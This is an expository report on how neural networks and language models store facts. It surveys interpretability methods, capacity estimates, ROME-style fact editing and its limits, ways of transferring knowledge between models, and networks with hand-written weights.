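The researchers began by removing as much of the model as possible. For athletes whose names have two tokens, they added the vectors for the two tokens and passed the sum through five MLP layers. This cut-down version still named the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. They could then read the sport from the output of these layers using a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. This was enough to tell basketball players from the other athletes.

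They then tested explanations of what happens inside those layers. The simplest was that single neurons detect a full name. Such a neuron would respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, but not to Michael Smith or Keith Jordan, and would add "basketball" directly to the output. They found neurons that responded much more strongly to the full name. But in the neurons that affected the sport directly, much of this extra response was already present in their inputs, so earlier neurons must have helped produce it.

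The next explanation was that the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, as a hash function does, and the later layers look up the sport for each code. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe applied to their output should do no better than chance. Instead, the probe improved steadily from layer to layer, which ruled out a clean division into two stages. A looser version of the idea might still be partly right, but the team found that very hard to prove or disprove.

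After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person, they largely gave up on this goal. They recommended that other researchers treat the early MLP layers as a black box that turns names into facts and study how the rest of the model uses those facts.

They explain the failure by pointing out that knowing Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett played baseball, so the network has no general rule to learn. It needs something like a large table, and nothing in training favors arranging that table in a way people can follow. The blog Bayesian Investor argued similarly in 2017 that a trained network is hard to understand mainly because the information it encodes is complex, much like a tax code.

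However, a list of athletes and their sports also follows no general rule, and anyone can read it. A description of the weights must be long because the facts are arbitrary, and it is hard to follow because the facts share weights. The team also notes in a footnote that 1,500 facts are too few to determine what the five layers' neurons do, since there are about 50,000 of them.

A person can enter any athlete's name into the model and read off the athlete's sport. But a probe on the output of the MLP layers mostly relies on the network to retrieve the fact, and then translates the result.

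### How much the weights can hold

It is much easier to find out how many facts a network can store than to find out how it stores them. Suppose that a set of facts gives each of n keys one of s possible values. There are sⁿ such sets, and the network needs a different setting of its weights for each of them. If it has P parameters and each can usefully hold b bits, it has 2^(bP) settings, so

bP ≥ n log₂ s

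A million facts with 1,024 possible answers each therefore require at least 10 million bits. According to Dugan and colleagues, several groups have found that trained language models come within a constant factor of this limit as the number of facts grows. That constant factor is the number of bits per parameter, and estimates of it differ:

| Estimate | What the models learned | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a million such facts |
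|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) | Invented biographies, each fact seen about 100 times | about 1 | 10 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) | The same, each fact seen about 1,000 times | about 2 | 5 million |
| Morris and colleagues (2025) | Random sequences | about 3.6 | 2.8 million |

The figures differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained their models on texts about invented people, including details such as their birthplaces and employers, and counted only the information that the models could reproduce as facts, so their estimate is a lower bound on what the weights contain. John Morris and colleagues used random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and counted how many bits the trained model saved in describing the data. A model can use all its capacity to memorise such sequences and doesn't have to store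 them in a form it can use to answer questions.

The amount of training also matters. The same kind of model stored about twice as much when each fact appeared ten times as often in its training. Both groups' figures are far below the 16 or 32 bits that a computer typically uses to store each parameter. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, going from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not increase how much the model could store.

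Capacity also depends on how easily the network can separate the possible answers. Suppose one answer's vector is (1, 0) and another's is (2, 0). If the network outputs (1, 0), the first answer scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the network gives the second. To give the first, it has to output something like (−1, 0), so that the first answer scores −1 and the second −2. Dugan and colleagues defined a measure of how well a set of answer vectors can be separated, and found that it predicted, with an R² above 97%, how large an MLP must be to store a set of facts. The measure worked both for MLPs trained by gradient descent and for MLPs whose weights the researchers calculated directly.

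An engineer can use these results to estimate how large a network has to be, but not to find where it stores a particular fact, such as someone's birthplace. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, late 2025) still described the mechanisms behind fact storage as unclear.

### What researchers can read now

Three newer approaches have made parts of trained networks readable. The first replaces the MLP layers with a substitute that is easier to interpret. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They gave the substitute far more units than the original layers and trained it with a penalty for using many units at once. Each unit, or feature, then tends to respond to something people can name, such as Texas or rhyming words. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows how strongly the active features affect each other and the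 answer.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When the model completed "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour Austin. To test this, the team replaced the activity for Texas in the original model with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

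Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. These figures measure how often the method worked on chosen prompts, not how much of the model's knowledge people can read. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given and don't show why a head attends to particular tokens.

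The substitute may also produce Austin from Texas in a different way from the original weights, because it learns by reproducing the outputs of the MLP layers. The California test makes it likely that the original model goes through an intermediate step about the state, but it doesn't show how the weights store the link from Texas to Austin.

A list of active features also isn't enough to identify which proposition a system represents. In Chalmers's example, a system with active concepts for killing and for humans might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He also wants to know whether the system takes a proposition to be true, has it as a goal, or is only supposing it. As a long-term aim, he proposes "thought logging", a running record of the most relevant of these attitudes in an AI system.

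The second approach works on the weights themselves. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They look for a split in which each input needs only a few components, so that partly or completely removing the others doesn't change the network's output. In the example with three facts, an ideal method would recover the separate matrices for Kenya, Japan and Peru from their sum. It would need to use the inputs the memory receives, because other facts could produce the same sum. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the right components in small networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

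In larger models, researchers have separated broad types of knowledge. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) divided the weights of a seven-billion-parameter language model into directions, according to how sharply the loss rises when the weights change along each one. Removing the directions that affect the loss little on average took away most of the model's ability to recite passages from its training data but left its logical reasoning largely intact. Arithmetic and recall of facts got worse. This suggests that facts depend more on specialised directions in the weights than logical reasoning does, but it doesn't identify the direction for any single fact.

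The third approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) by forcing nearly all of a transformer's weights to be zero during training on Python code. This left so few connections that they could trace complete mechanisms for simple tasks. One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One MLP unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

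For tasks such as closing a quotation, the mechanisms that Gao and colleagues found in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When they switched off everything else in a sparse model, it could still do the task. However, sparse models need about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Success with closing quotations is also weak evidence that the method would make a model's knowledge of 1,500 athletes' sports readable, because one rule covers every quotation and no such rule covers the athletes.

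These methods show that networks represent items more separately than Ramsey, Stich and Garon expected, at least in their activations. For example, replacing a feature for Texas with one for California can change a particular answer, which shows that the feature has its own effect on that answer. The evidence for separate items in the weights is much weaker, and most of it comes from small or unusually designed networks.

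### Deleting parts of a microprocessor

Many of these studies test an explanation by switching off part of a network and watching what happens. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied this test and other standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the type of chip in early Atari and Apple computers. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the right explanation.

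The simulated chip ran three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and recorded which games still started:

- Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference.
- Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games.
- The other 385 each stopped one or two of the games.

Disabling some transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*, but no transistor on the chip is specific to any one game. The transistors form parts such as adders and registers, which every program can use, and the game itself is in the program that the chip runs. A transistor can be essential to one game because the others never need the operation it helps to carry out. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might mistakenly conclude that the disabled part was responsible for the one behavior that was lost.

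The same thing happens in the memory with three facts. Setting each of its weights to zero in turn changes the answers as follows, with mistakes in bold:

| Weight set to zero | Kenya | Japan | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | Nairobi | **Lima** | Lima |
| 0.76 | Nairobi | Tokyo | Lima |
| −1.12 | **Lima** | Tokyo | Lima |
| 1.16 | Nairobi | Tokyo | **Nairobi** |

Each of the four weights contains a contribution from every fact, though someone who had only these results might conclude that the memory has one weight for Japan, one for Kenya, one for Peru and a spare. Deleting a weight causes a mistake when it changes the scores by more than the right answer's lead, and here each deletion happens to do that for at most one country.

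## Changing single facts in a network and moving them to another

Deleting a weight from the three-fact memory can destroy a fact, but an item copy requires adding a fact without damaging the others. Philosophers asked whether a surgeon could do this to a brain long before anyone could try it on a language model.

### A brother in Cleveland

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Dennett (1975) examined the idea that brains store beliefs as sentences in an inner code. He later retold his main example in a short talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?* A surgeon who has learned the code writes "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into a patient's brain. When the patient wakes up, the surgeon asks whether he has siblings, and the patient mentions the brother. The surgeon then asks for the brother's name.

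The patient might invent details, saying that his brother is called Alfonso, drives a taxi, and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. In that case, the surgeon has inserted something that produces a whole set of beliefs. Or the patient might wonder why he said he had a brother, since he is an only child. Then the surgeon hasn't inserted a belief, because the apparent belief disappeared as soon as the patient thought about it. Dennett also considers a patient who keeps saying both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother. Dennett thinks nobody would say this patient believes he has a brother.

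He concludes that beliefs come in systems. A belief has to fit with many others, unlike a sentence, which someone can write on paper and store by itself.

People do sometimes learn isolated facts, though. A man could find out from a lawyer's letter that he has an older brother in Cleveland, and the letter might not give a name. He couldn't tell anyone the brother's name, but he would remember the letter, and he would probably start to doubt some of what his parents had told him. A surgeon who wanted the belief to last would have to supply something like the letter too. So the operation may still be possible, but the surgeon would have to write more than one sentence, and what to write would depend on the patient's other beliefs.

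A symbolic system automatically derives some facts from others. For example, it can work out who Anna's grandchildren are from statements about parents. Researchers can now check whether a neural network does anything similar, because they can write a single fact into it.

### How ROME writes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. One of their examples moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. They treated the second matrix of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory, like the one that holds the three capitals, and added a new pair to it:

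1. Choose a layer. They used causal tracing, which pointed to the middle layers of the model.
2. Find the key, k\*. Run the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle", and record the numbers that enter the second matrix at the last token of the name. Average them over about 50 texts with random beginnings, so that the key doesn't depend on the words before the name.
3. Find the value, v\*. Keep the weights fixed, and use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that position. The loss also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
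4. Change the matrix so that k\* gives v\*.

The last step has an exact formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*) · k\*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already in use. Nobody has a list of these keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*) · k. Of all the changes that give the right value for k\*, this one has the smallest total squared effect on the outputs for existing keys. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

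The memory of three capitals is small enough to edit by hand. Suppose someone wants it to answer "Lima" for Kenya:

- Kenya's key is (0.8, 0.6), and the memory currently outputs (1.8, −0.2).
- Lima's value is (1, 1), so the output has to change by (−0.8, 1.2).
- C⁻¹k\* is (0.688, 0.216), and its product with the key is 0.68.
- Λ is therefore (−0.8, 1.2) / 0.68, or about (−1.18, 1.76).

After the update, the top row of the matrix is 0.87 and 0.51, and the bottom row is 0.09 and 1.54. Every weight has changed. The table shows the answers after this edit and after a different one that writes "Tokyo" for Kenya, with damage to other facts in bold:

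| Question | Original answer | After writing Lima | After writing Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Nairobi | Lima | Tokyo |
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | **Lima** |
| Peru | Lima | Lima | **Tokyo** |

The first edit works, although Tokyo's lead over Lima for Japan shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.24. The second edit needs a bigger change to the output and spoils the other two facts. A real MLP layer has thousands of dimensions, so its keys overlap much less and most single edits do less harm.

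To use ROME, Meng and colleagues had to know which layer and token to target, and that the layer behaves roughly like a linear memory. They didn't have to know the model's code for the Space Needle or for Paris. The model produced the code for the Space Needle when it read the name, and gradient descent found the code for Paris by adjusting a vector until the model gave the desired answer. In this report's notation, they obtained m(c) mostly by using R, much as the researchers who implanted a memory in mice used the *c-fos* gene to find the right cells.

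Meng and colleagues tested their editing method, ROME, on 10,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After the edits, the model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before. But ordinary training of one layer on the new statement reached 99.6%, so a high score on the statement itself is poor evidence that anyone understands how the model stores facts. On a harder test, which used false statements the model was unlikely to have seen, they reported that ROME's edits carried over to other wordings and left similar subjects alone, while the other methods did well on only one of the two.

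Even a successful edit works in one direction. It links the name "Space Needle" to Paris, but it doesn't add the Space Needle to the sights the model lists for Paris. Changing both would take a second edit with a different key.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

If ROME replaces a fact in the place where the model stores it, it should work best in the layers that causal tracing picks out for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how important a given layer was. They then used ROME to write a false answer into that layer, and scored the result as

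(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

An edit that raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, which ROME uses by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing results and the editing scores was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

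ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so much of the variation behind the 94.7% probably comes from failures there. The choice among the other layers made little difference to the average score, which also left little variation for the tracing results to explain. Still, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, other models and other measures of success. Causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 changed them.

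One likely reason is that every block adds its output to the same running vector, so a layer that adds a strong push towards Paris can outweigh a push towards Seattle from elsewhere in the network. If so, the old fact may still be in the weights after the edit, and a successful edit doesn't show that the editor found where it was stored.

Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing more like tracing. In one version, they added noise to the subject's name, as tracing does, and edited the model to give the true answer despite the noise. The tracing results were then related to how well the edits worked. Even so, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

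Some later users of ROME have dropped the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, and applied each update to the layer that the EasyEdit toolkit selects by default. A researcher doesn't need to know where the model stores a particular judgement to edit it this way.

### The brother's name

Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits with questions about what should follow from each. For example, after an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also output that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny's daughter. The editing methods they tested, including ROME, often failed to produce such changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results.

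Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with questions that combine two or more facts. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. The edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but failed most of the questions that depended on it, much like Dennett's patient, who says that he has a brother and that he is an only child.

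These models could often work out the consequences of a fact in the prompt, so the main problem wasn't how they used a fact once they had it. The main problem may be the order of the layers. To say which river runs near the relocated Space Needle, the model has to get from the Space Needle to Paris and then from Paris to the Seine. By the time it retrieves "Paris", it may already be past the layers that hold facts about Paris. When the word "Paris" is in the prompt, those layers process it as usual. The delay can't always prevent the second step, since Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin in a single pass through its layers.

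A symbolic system can store "the Space Needle is in Paris" once and derive the consequences when someone asks. A network that can't derive a consequence needs a separate edit for it, and the person editing has to think of that consequence first.

Later work has also questioned the high scores for the edited facts themselves. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested editing methods under conditions closer to ordinary use and found an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The earlier scores were inflated mainly by teacher forcing, a testing practice in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer as the model generates each new one. If the right answer is "Rio de Janeiro", a model that would have started with "Brasília" is still given "Rio de" before it generates the last word. The tester also stops the model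 at the end of the right answer, so the model can't go on to contradict that answer.

Yang and colleagues also found that the methods failed badly after 1,000 successive edits to one model. Each edit disturbs other facts slightly, and the damage accumulates. Even a single ROME edit could occasionally ruin a model's output completely. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues traced this to the code for ROME, which used an averaged key in one part of the formula and an unaveraged key in another. Using the averaged key throughout solved that problem.

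A method called AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2024, tries to prevent the gradual damage. It limits each update to directions that the keys of existing facts hardly use. If P is the matrix that keeps only those directions and K contains the existing keys, PK is close to zero. An update of the form ΔP then leaves the outputs for those keys almost unchanged:

(W + ΔP)K = WK + ΔPK ≈ WK

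This method wouldn't work for the three-capital memory, because its keys already take up both of its dimensions. A large network has more room, though each new fact uses some of it.

### Two AIs and an apple

Editing can put a fact into a second network, but the fact must first be extracted from the original network in a form the second can use. Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed this problem in the debate where they argued about Cyc. They wanted to know whether future AIs would improve together by trading what they learned or whether one could get far ahead of the others.

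In December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that it would be difficult for AIs to trade what they had learned. At that time, someone writing a chess program could get a database of old games but not another program's learned understanding of chess. He expected trouble even between two AIs running the same code. If each formed its own concept of an apple on first seeing one, whatever they later learned about apples would be "written in a different language". He suggested that if the two AIs saw the same apple at the same moment, they could identify a concept they both had, and build up a common language from such cases. He also allowed for exceptions, such as AIs designed to share knowledge with each other.

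Hanson replied three days later that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then converge. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail, but later companies mostly made small variations on whatever had worked. He thought AI would also converge once developers had customers, and that common standards would let them share content.

He was largely right about the convergence. By 2023 most leading language models were transformers, but people who revisited the debate that year disagreed about what this meant for trading knowledge. One called Hanson the clear winner, because engineers routinely reused parts of one trained network in another, connected language models to image models, and averaged the weights of related networks. Others sided with Yudkowsky, saying that companies trained nearly every new language model from scratch and that two existing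 models could learn from each other's outputs but not their internal knowledge.

Yudkowsky's apple example already assumed identical code, so convergence on the transformer doesn't settle the matter. One participant in the 2023 discussion proposed a better test. Researchers would train one transformer on data that contains fact X but not fact Y, and another on data that contains Y but not X. They would then try to give each model the fact it lacks without retraining it from scratch. The participant didn't think anyone could do this easily.

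Another proposed joining a language model trained only on English to one trained only on Japanese. He expected a small connecting network to turn them into a translator using less than 1% of the computing power used to train them, though he didn't know of anyone who had tried. A third thought engineers had little reason to try such things, because most large models are trained on similar text and already store the same facts.

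### Averaging weights

In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues trained several copies of one pretrained image model a little further, each with different settings, and averaged the copies' weights without decoding what any copy stored. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single copy.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues used a related method the same year. If θ₀ is the list of weights in the original model and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights after further training on two different tasks, the combined model has the weights

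θ₀ + a[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀)]

where a is a number that the engineer chooses by testing. The combined model could do both tasks, usually a little less well than the specialised models.

The associative memory helps explain why this can work. Suppose training on fact X adds one matrix to W and training on fact Y adds another. Their sum stores both facts if the facts' keys don't overlap much. Someone who starts from one base model could therefore have a fair chance of passing a version of the X and Y test.

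The shared starting point is essential, however. Take two tiny networks that receive either (1, 0) or (0, 1) as input. In the first, hidden unit 1 responds only to (1, 0) and unit 2 only to (0, 1). In the second, the units' roles and outgoing weights are swapped, so both networks give the same answers. If an engineer averages the two networks' weights, both hidden units end up with incoming weights of (0.5, 0.5). Each unit responds with 0.5 to either input, so the new network gives the same answer to both.

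Networks with a common pretrained ancestor mostly avoid this, because each unit keeps roughly the role it had in the ancestor. For networks that start from different random weights, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) partly solved the problem by reordering the units of one network to match the other before averaging. This worked well for some wide image networks trained on small pictures, and less well for narrower ones. The procedure matches units by comparing their weights or activations, so it doesn't require knowing what any unit does.

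Yudkowsky's description of two languages is therefore fairly accurate for the weights of networks with separate origins. Even when two such networks differ only in the order of their units, simply averaging their weights doesn't work.

### Maps between activations

The activations of separately trained networks are easier to match. The usual method applies Yudkowsky's apple remedy to thousands of inputs. An engineer gives both networks the same inputs, records a vector h₁ from the first and h₂ from the second for each input, and finds the matrix A and vector b that make Ah₁ + b as close as possible to h₂ on average.

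Here is a two-dimensional case with made-up vectors:

| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Pear | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Lemon | (0.6, 0.8) | unknown |

With b set to zero, the only matrix that fits apple and pear rotates every vector by a quarter turn. It sends the first model's lemon to (−0.8, 0.6), even though lemon wasn't one of the examples. The vector will represent lemon in the second model too if that model relates lemons to apples and pears in the same way. But if the second model has never learned about lemons, its weights won't connect the vector with sourness or yellow skin.

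Jack Merullo and colleagues (2022) used such a map to connect an image model to a language model. They kept both models fixed and trained only the linear map between them, on captioned pictures. The language model could then describe new pictures. It got fewer details right when the image model had learned without any text, but even then it often identified the general kind of thing in the picture. The two models were trained separately and on different kinds of data, so this result counts against the idea that one model's learned concepts can never be translated into another's. But the researchers moved the content with a learned map, without working out what any direction in either model meant.

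In 2025 Alan Chen and colleagues used linear maps between language models of different sizes to transfer directions that detect or change a particular feature, such as a probe for some property of a text, from the smaller model to the larger one. People had usually labelled the feature in the smaller model first, and so had decoded a little of the content. The map still did the translation, and it transferred a way of recognising something that both models had already learned.

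All of these maps need paired examples. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) showed that, for some models, even this isn't necessary. They worked with text embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to whole passages so that similar passages get similar vectors. They collected embeddings of one set of texts from the first model and of different texts from the second, and trained a network to translate between them under several conditions:

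- A second network should be unable to tell the translations from real embeddings in the target model.
- An embedding translated there and back should return to where it started.
- Passages that were close together before translation should stay close together.

The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct vectors, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Jha and colleagues could also work out some of what the original texts were about from the embeddings alone.

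Like the method for recovering names from random tokens, this one compares two large structures, but here they consist of vectors. It goes further than Yudkowsky's remedy because it doesn't require showing both models the same apple. But the models had learned from large amounts of broadly similar text, which probably gave their embeddings similar arrangements. Translating an embedding also conveys only what one passage is about, without giving the second model any of the facts in the first model's weights.

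### Sending parameters and internal states

Moving stored facts directly means taking them from one model's weights and putting them in another's. Ming Zhong and colleagues tried this in 2023 with language models of different sizes. They picked out the larger model's most important weights for a task, cut them down to fit the smaller model, and used them as the starting point for a low-rank correction, which they then trained. The smaller model did better than with an ordinary starting point. Yuqiao Tan and colleagues looked at this approach again in 2025, along with a version that aligned the two models before moving anything. They found that neither worked reliably and attributed this to differences in how models of different sizes arrange and use their weights.

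These experiments used a score to select the weights, without identifying any fact stored in them. The additional training also makes the benefit harder to interpret, since the smaller model could learn much of the task from the examples.

Internal states have been easier to send. As a transformer reads a text, it stores the keys and values that its attention layers compute at each position, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Tianyu Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate one language model's stored keys and values into the form another uses and blend them with the second model's own. The second model then answered a range of test questions about twice as fast as when the first sent it a written message, and was a few percentage points more accurate. Again, the translation was learned, and people couldn't read what passed between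 the models.

This comes close to sharing fact X with a second model that has learned only Y. If the first model retrieves X while it reads a question, what it sends may include X. But the second model has X only for that conversation, and its weights don't change.

A much simpler way to store X in the second model is to ask the first model a question in English and write its answer into the second with ROME or a later method. This fits the definition of an item copy, and the person doing it knows exactly which fact has moved. But they never need to know how either model represents X, because the first model turns its own encoding into English and gradient descent finds the new encoding by testing vectors on the second model. The second model may still get the consequences of X wrong.

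## Networks with weights written by hand

When researchers edit a fact or move one between networks, gradient descent or another network usually finds the fact's encoding. People can also set a network's weights without training, which is the most direct test of whether understanding an encoding is enough to build a system that uses it. To write weights "by hand", someone works out a design, then uses a formula or a short program to fill in the numbers.

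### Addition on a seven-hour clock

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. On a seven-hour clock, 3 + 6 = 2, because nine is two more than seven. Researchers like to study small networks on this task because it has only p² possible inputs and one rule gives every answer.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for every weight in a network that adds two numbers modulo p. The network has p inputs for the first number, p inputs for the second, a layer of hidden units that square the weighted sum of their inputs, and p outputs. To compute 3 + 6, the user sets input 3 in the first group and input 6 in the second group to 1, and all others to 0. The answer is the number of the output with the highest value.

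Each hidden unit has a frequency k and three phases, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. Its weights are:

- cos(2πkx/p + φ₁) from the input for x in the first group
- cos(2πky/p + φ₂) from the input for y in the second group
- cos(2πkz/p + φ₃) to the output for z

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The unit adds the cosines for x and y and squares the sum. The square contains twice the product of the two cosines, and 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). One part of the result is therefore cos(2πk(x + y)/p + φ₁ + φ₂), which depends on the sum of the two numbers.
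2. Multiplying this part by the weight to output z gives, by the same rule, ½ cos(2πk(x + y − z)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃) and another term.
3. The builder sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, so the phases in that expression cancel. It now has its largest possible value, ½, when z is the right answer.
4. All the other terms still contain a phase. If many units have the same frequency but different phases, these terms cancel each other, while the useful ones add up.

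For 3 + 6 with p = 7, the useful cosines at the three different frequencies are:

| Output z | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

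Gromov chose the phases at random, so the unwanted terms cancel only approximately, and the network becomes more accurate as it gets wider. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) presents the same solution, also with random phases. On a seven-hour clock, evenly spaced phases make the cancellation exact. The builder can use six units for each frequency, with φ₁ at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on up to 300°, and φ₂ four times as large as φ₁. This network has 18 hidden units and 378 weights. For each of the 49 questions, it outputs 9 for the right answer and −1.5 for every wrong one.

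Gromov also trained networks of this type with ordinary gradient descent on about half of the possible sums. They first memorised those sums and only much later began to compute the others correctly, a delayed jump called grokking. By then their weights were close to cosines with the frequencies in the formula, and their phases roughly obeyed φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units, because training could adjust the phases to improve the cancellation. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) found similar weights in networks trained to add four numbers modulo 11.

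This is the strongest case for the idea that understanding how a system stores knowledge tells us how to build one. Someone who understands these cosine weights can write both the store and the reader for any p without a trained network to copy from.

The formula also works for sums such as x² + y². Gromov's networks could learn to multiply as well, but he had no formula for those weights. A builder could derive one from number theory. Modulo 7, every non-zero number is a power of 3, so a network could multiply non-zero numbers by adding their exponents modulo 6. For example, 3 × 6 = 3¹ × 3³ = 3⁴ = 4. Zero would need separate handling. Training failed on x³ + xy² + y, which any programmer can calculate. Gromov's trained networks never got more than 1% of the unseen questions right.

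### Hand-built curve detectors

In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with part of InceptionV1, a network trained to recognise ordinary photographs. It has a group of units that respond to curves, each at a different angle. The team read the weights and worked out that these units combine the outputs of earlier units that detect lines and simpler curves. An earlier unit excites a curve detector if its line runs along the curve, and tends to inhibit it if the line cuts across. The pattern of weights rotates with the curve, so one description covers all the detectors.

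The team then wrote a program that set the weights of a replacement circuit from scratch, starting with simple edge filters. The hand-built detectors responded to curves much as the learned ones did. Removing the learned detectors made InceptionV1 less accurate, and replacing them with the hand-built ones restored much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

The missing accuracy gives a rough idea of how much the team's explanation of the curve detectors left out. A written explanation could have sounded complete even with those omissions. However, the test covered only one part of a trained network. The later layers, which use the curves to recognise a wheel or a dog's ear, were still learned.

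### Compiling a program into a transformer

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav made it possible to design whole transformers in a similar way by introducing RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. A calculation at a single position corresponds to an MLP layer. "Select" determines which positions attend to which others, and "aggregate" averages a value over the selected positions.

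In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. One of their examples calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In slightly simplified notation, it has three lines:

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the text "x a b x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the first line's values over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

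To compile the program, Tracr does roughly the following:

1. It works out which values each variable can have.
2. It reserves separate places for each variable in the vector that runs through the transformer. A token needs one place for each possible symbol, and a number such as "fraction" needs only one.
3. It sets the weights of an MLP layer so that a 1 in the place for the symbol "x" produces a 1 in the place for "is_x".
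4. It sets the queries and keys of an attention head so that every position up to the current one gets the same score. The attention weights are then equal, and the head's average of "is_x" is the fraction.
5. It arranges these parts in layers so that each value is ready before another part needs it.

People have written short RASP programs that reverse a text, sort it or check whether its brackets match. Peter Shaw and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 with ALTA, which allows loops. They compiled programs that add numbers of any length and one that solves SCAN, a test in which a system turns commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. They also studied algorithms that a transformer could run but that ordinary training failed to find.

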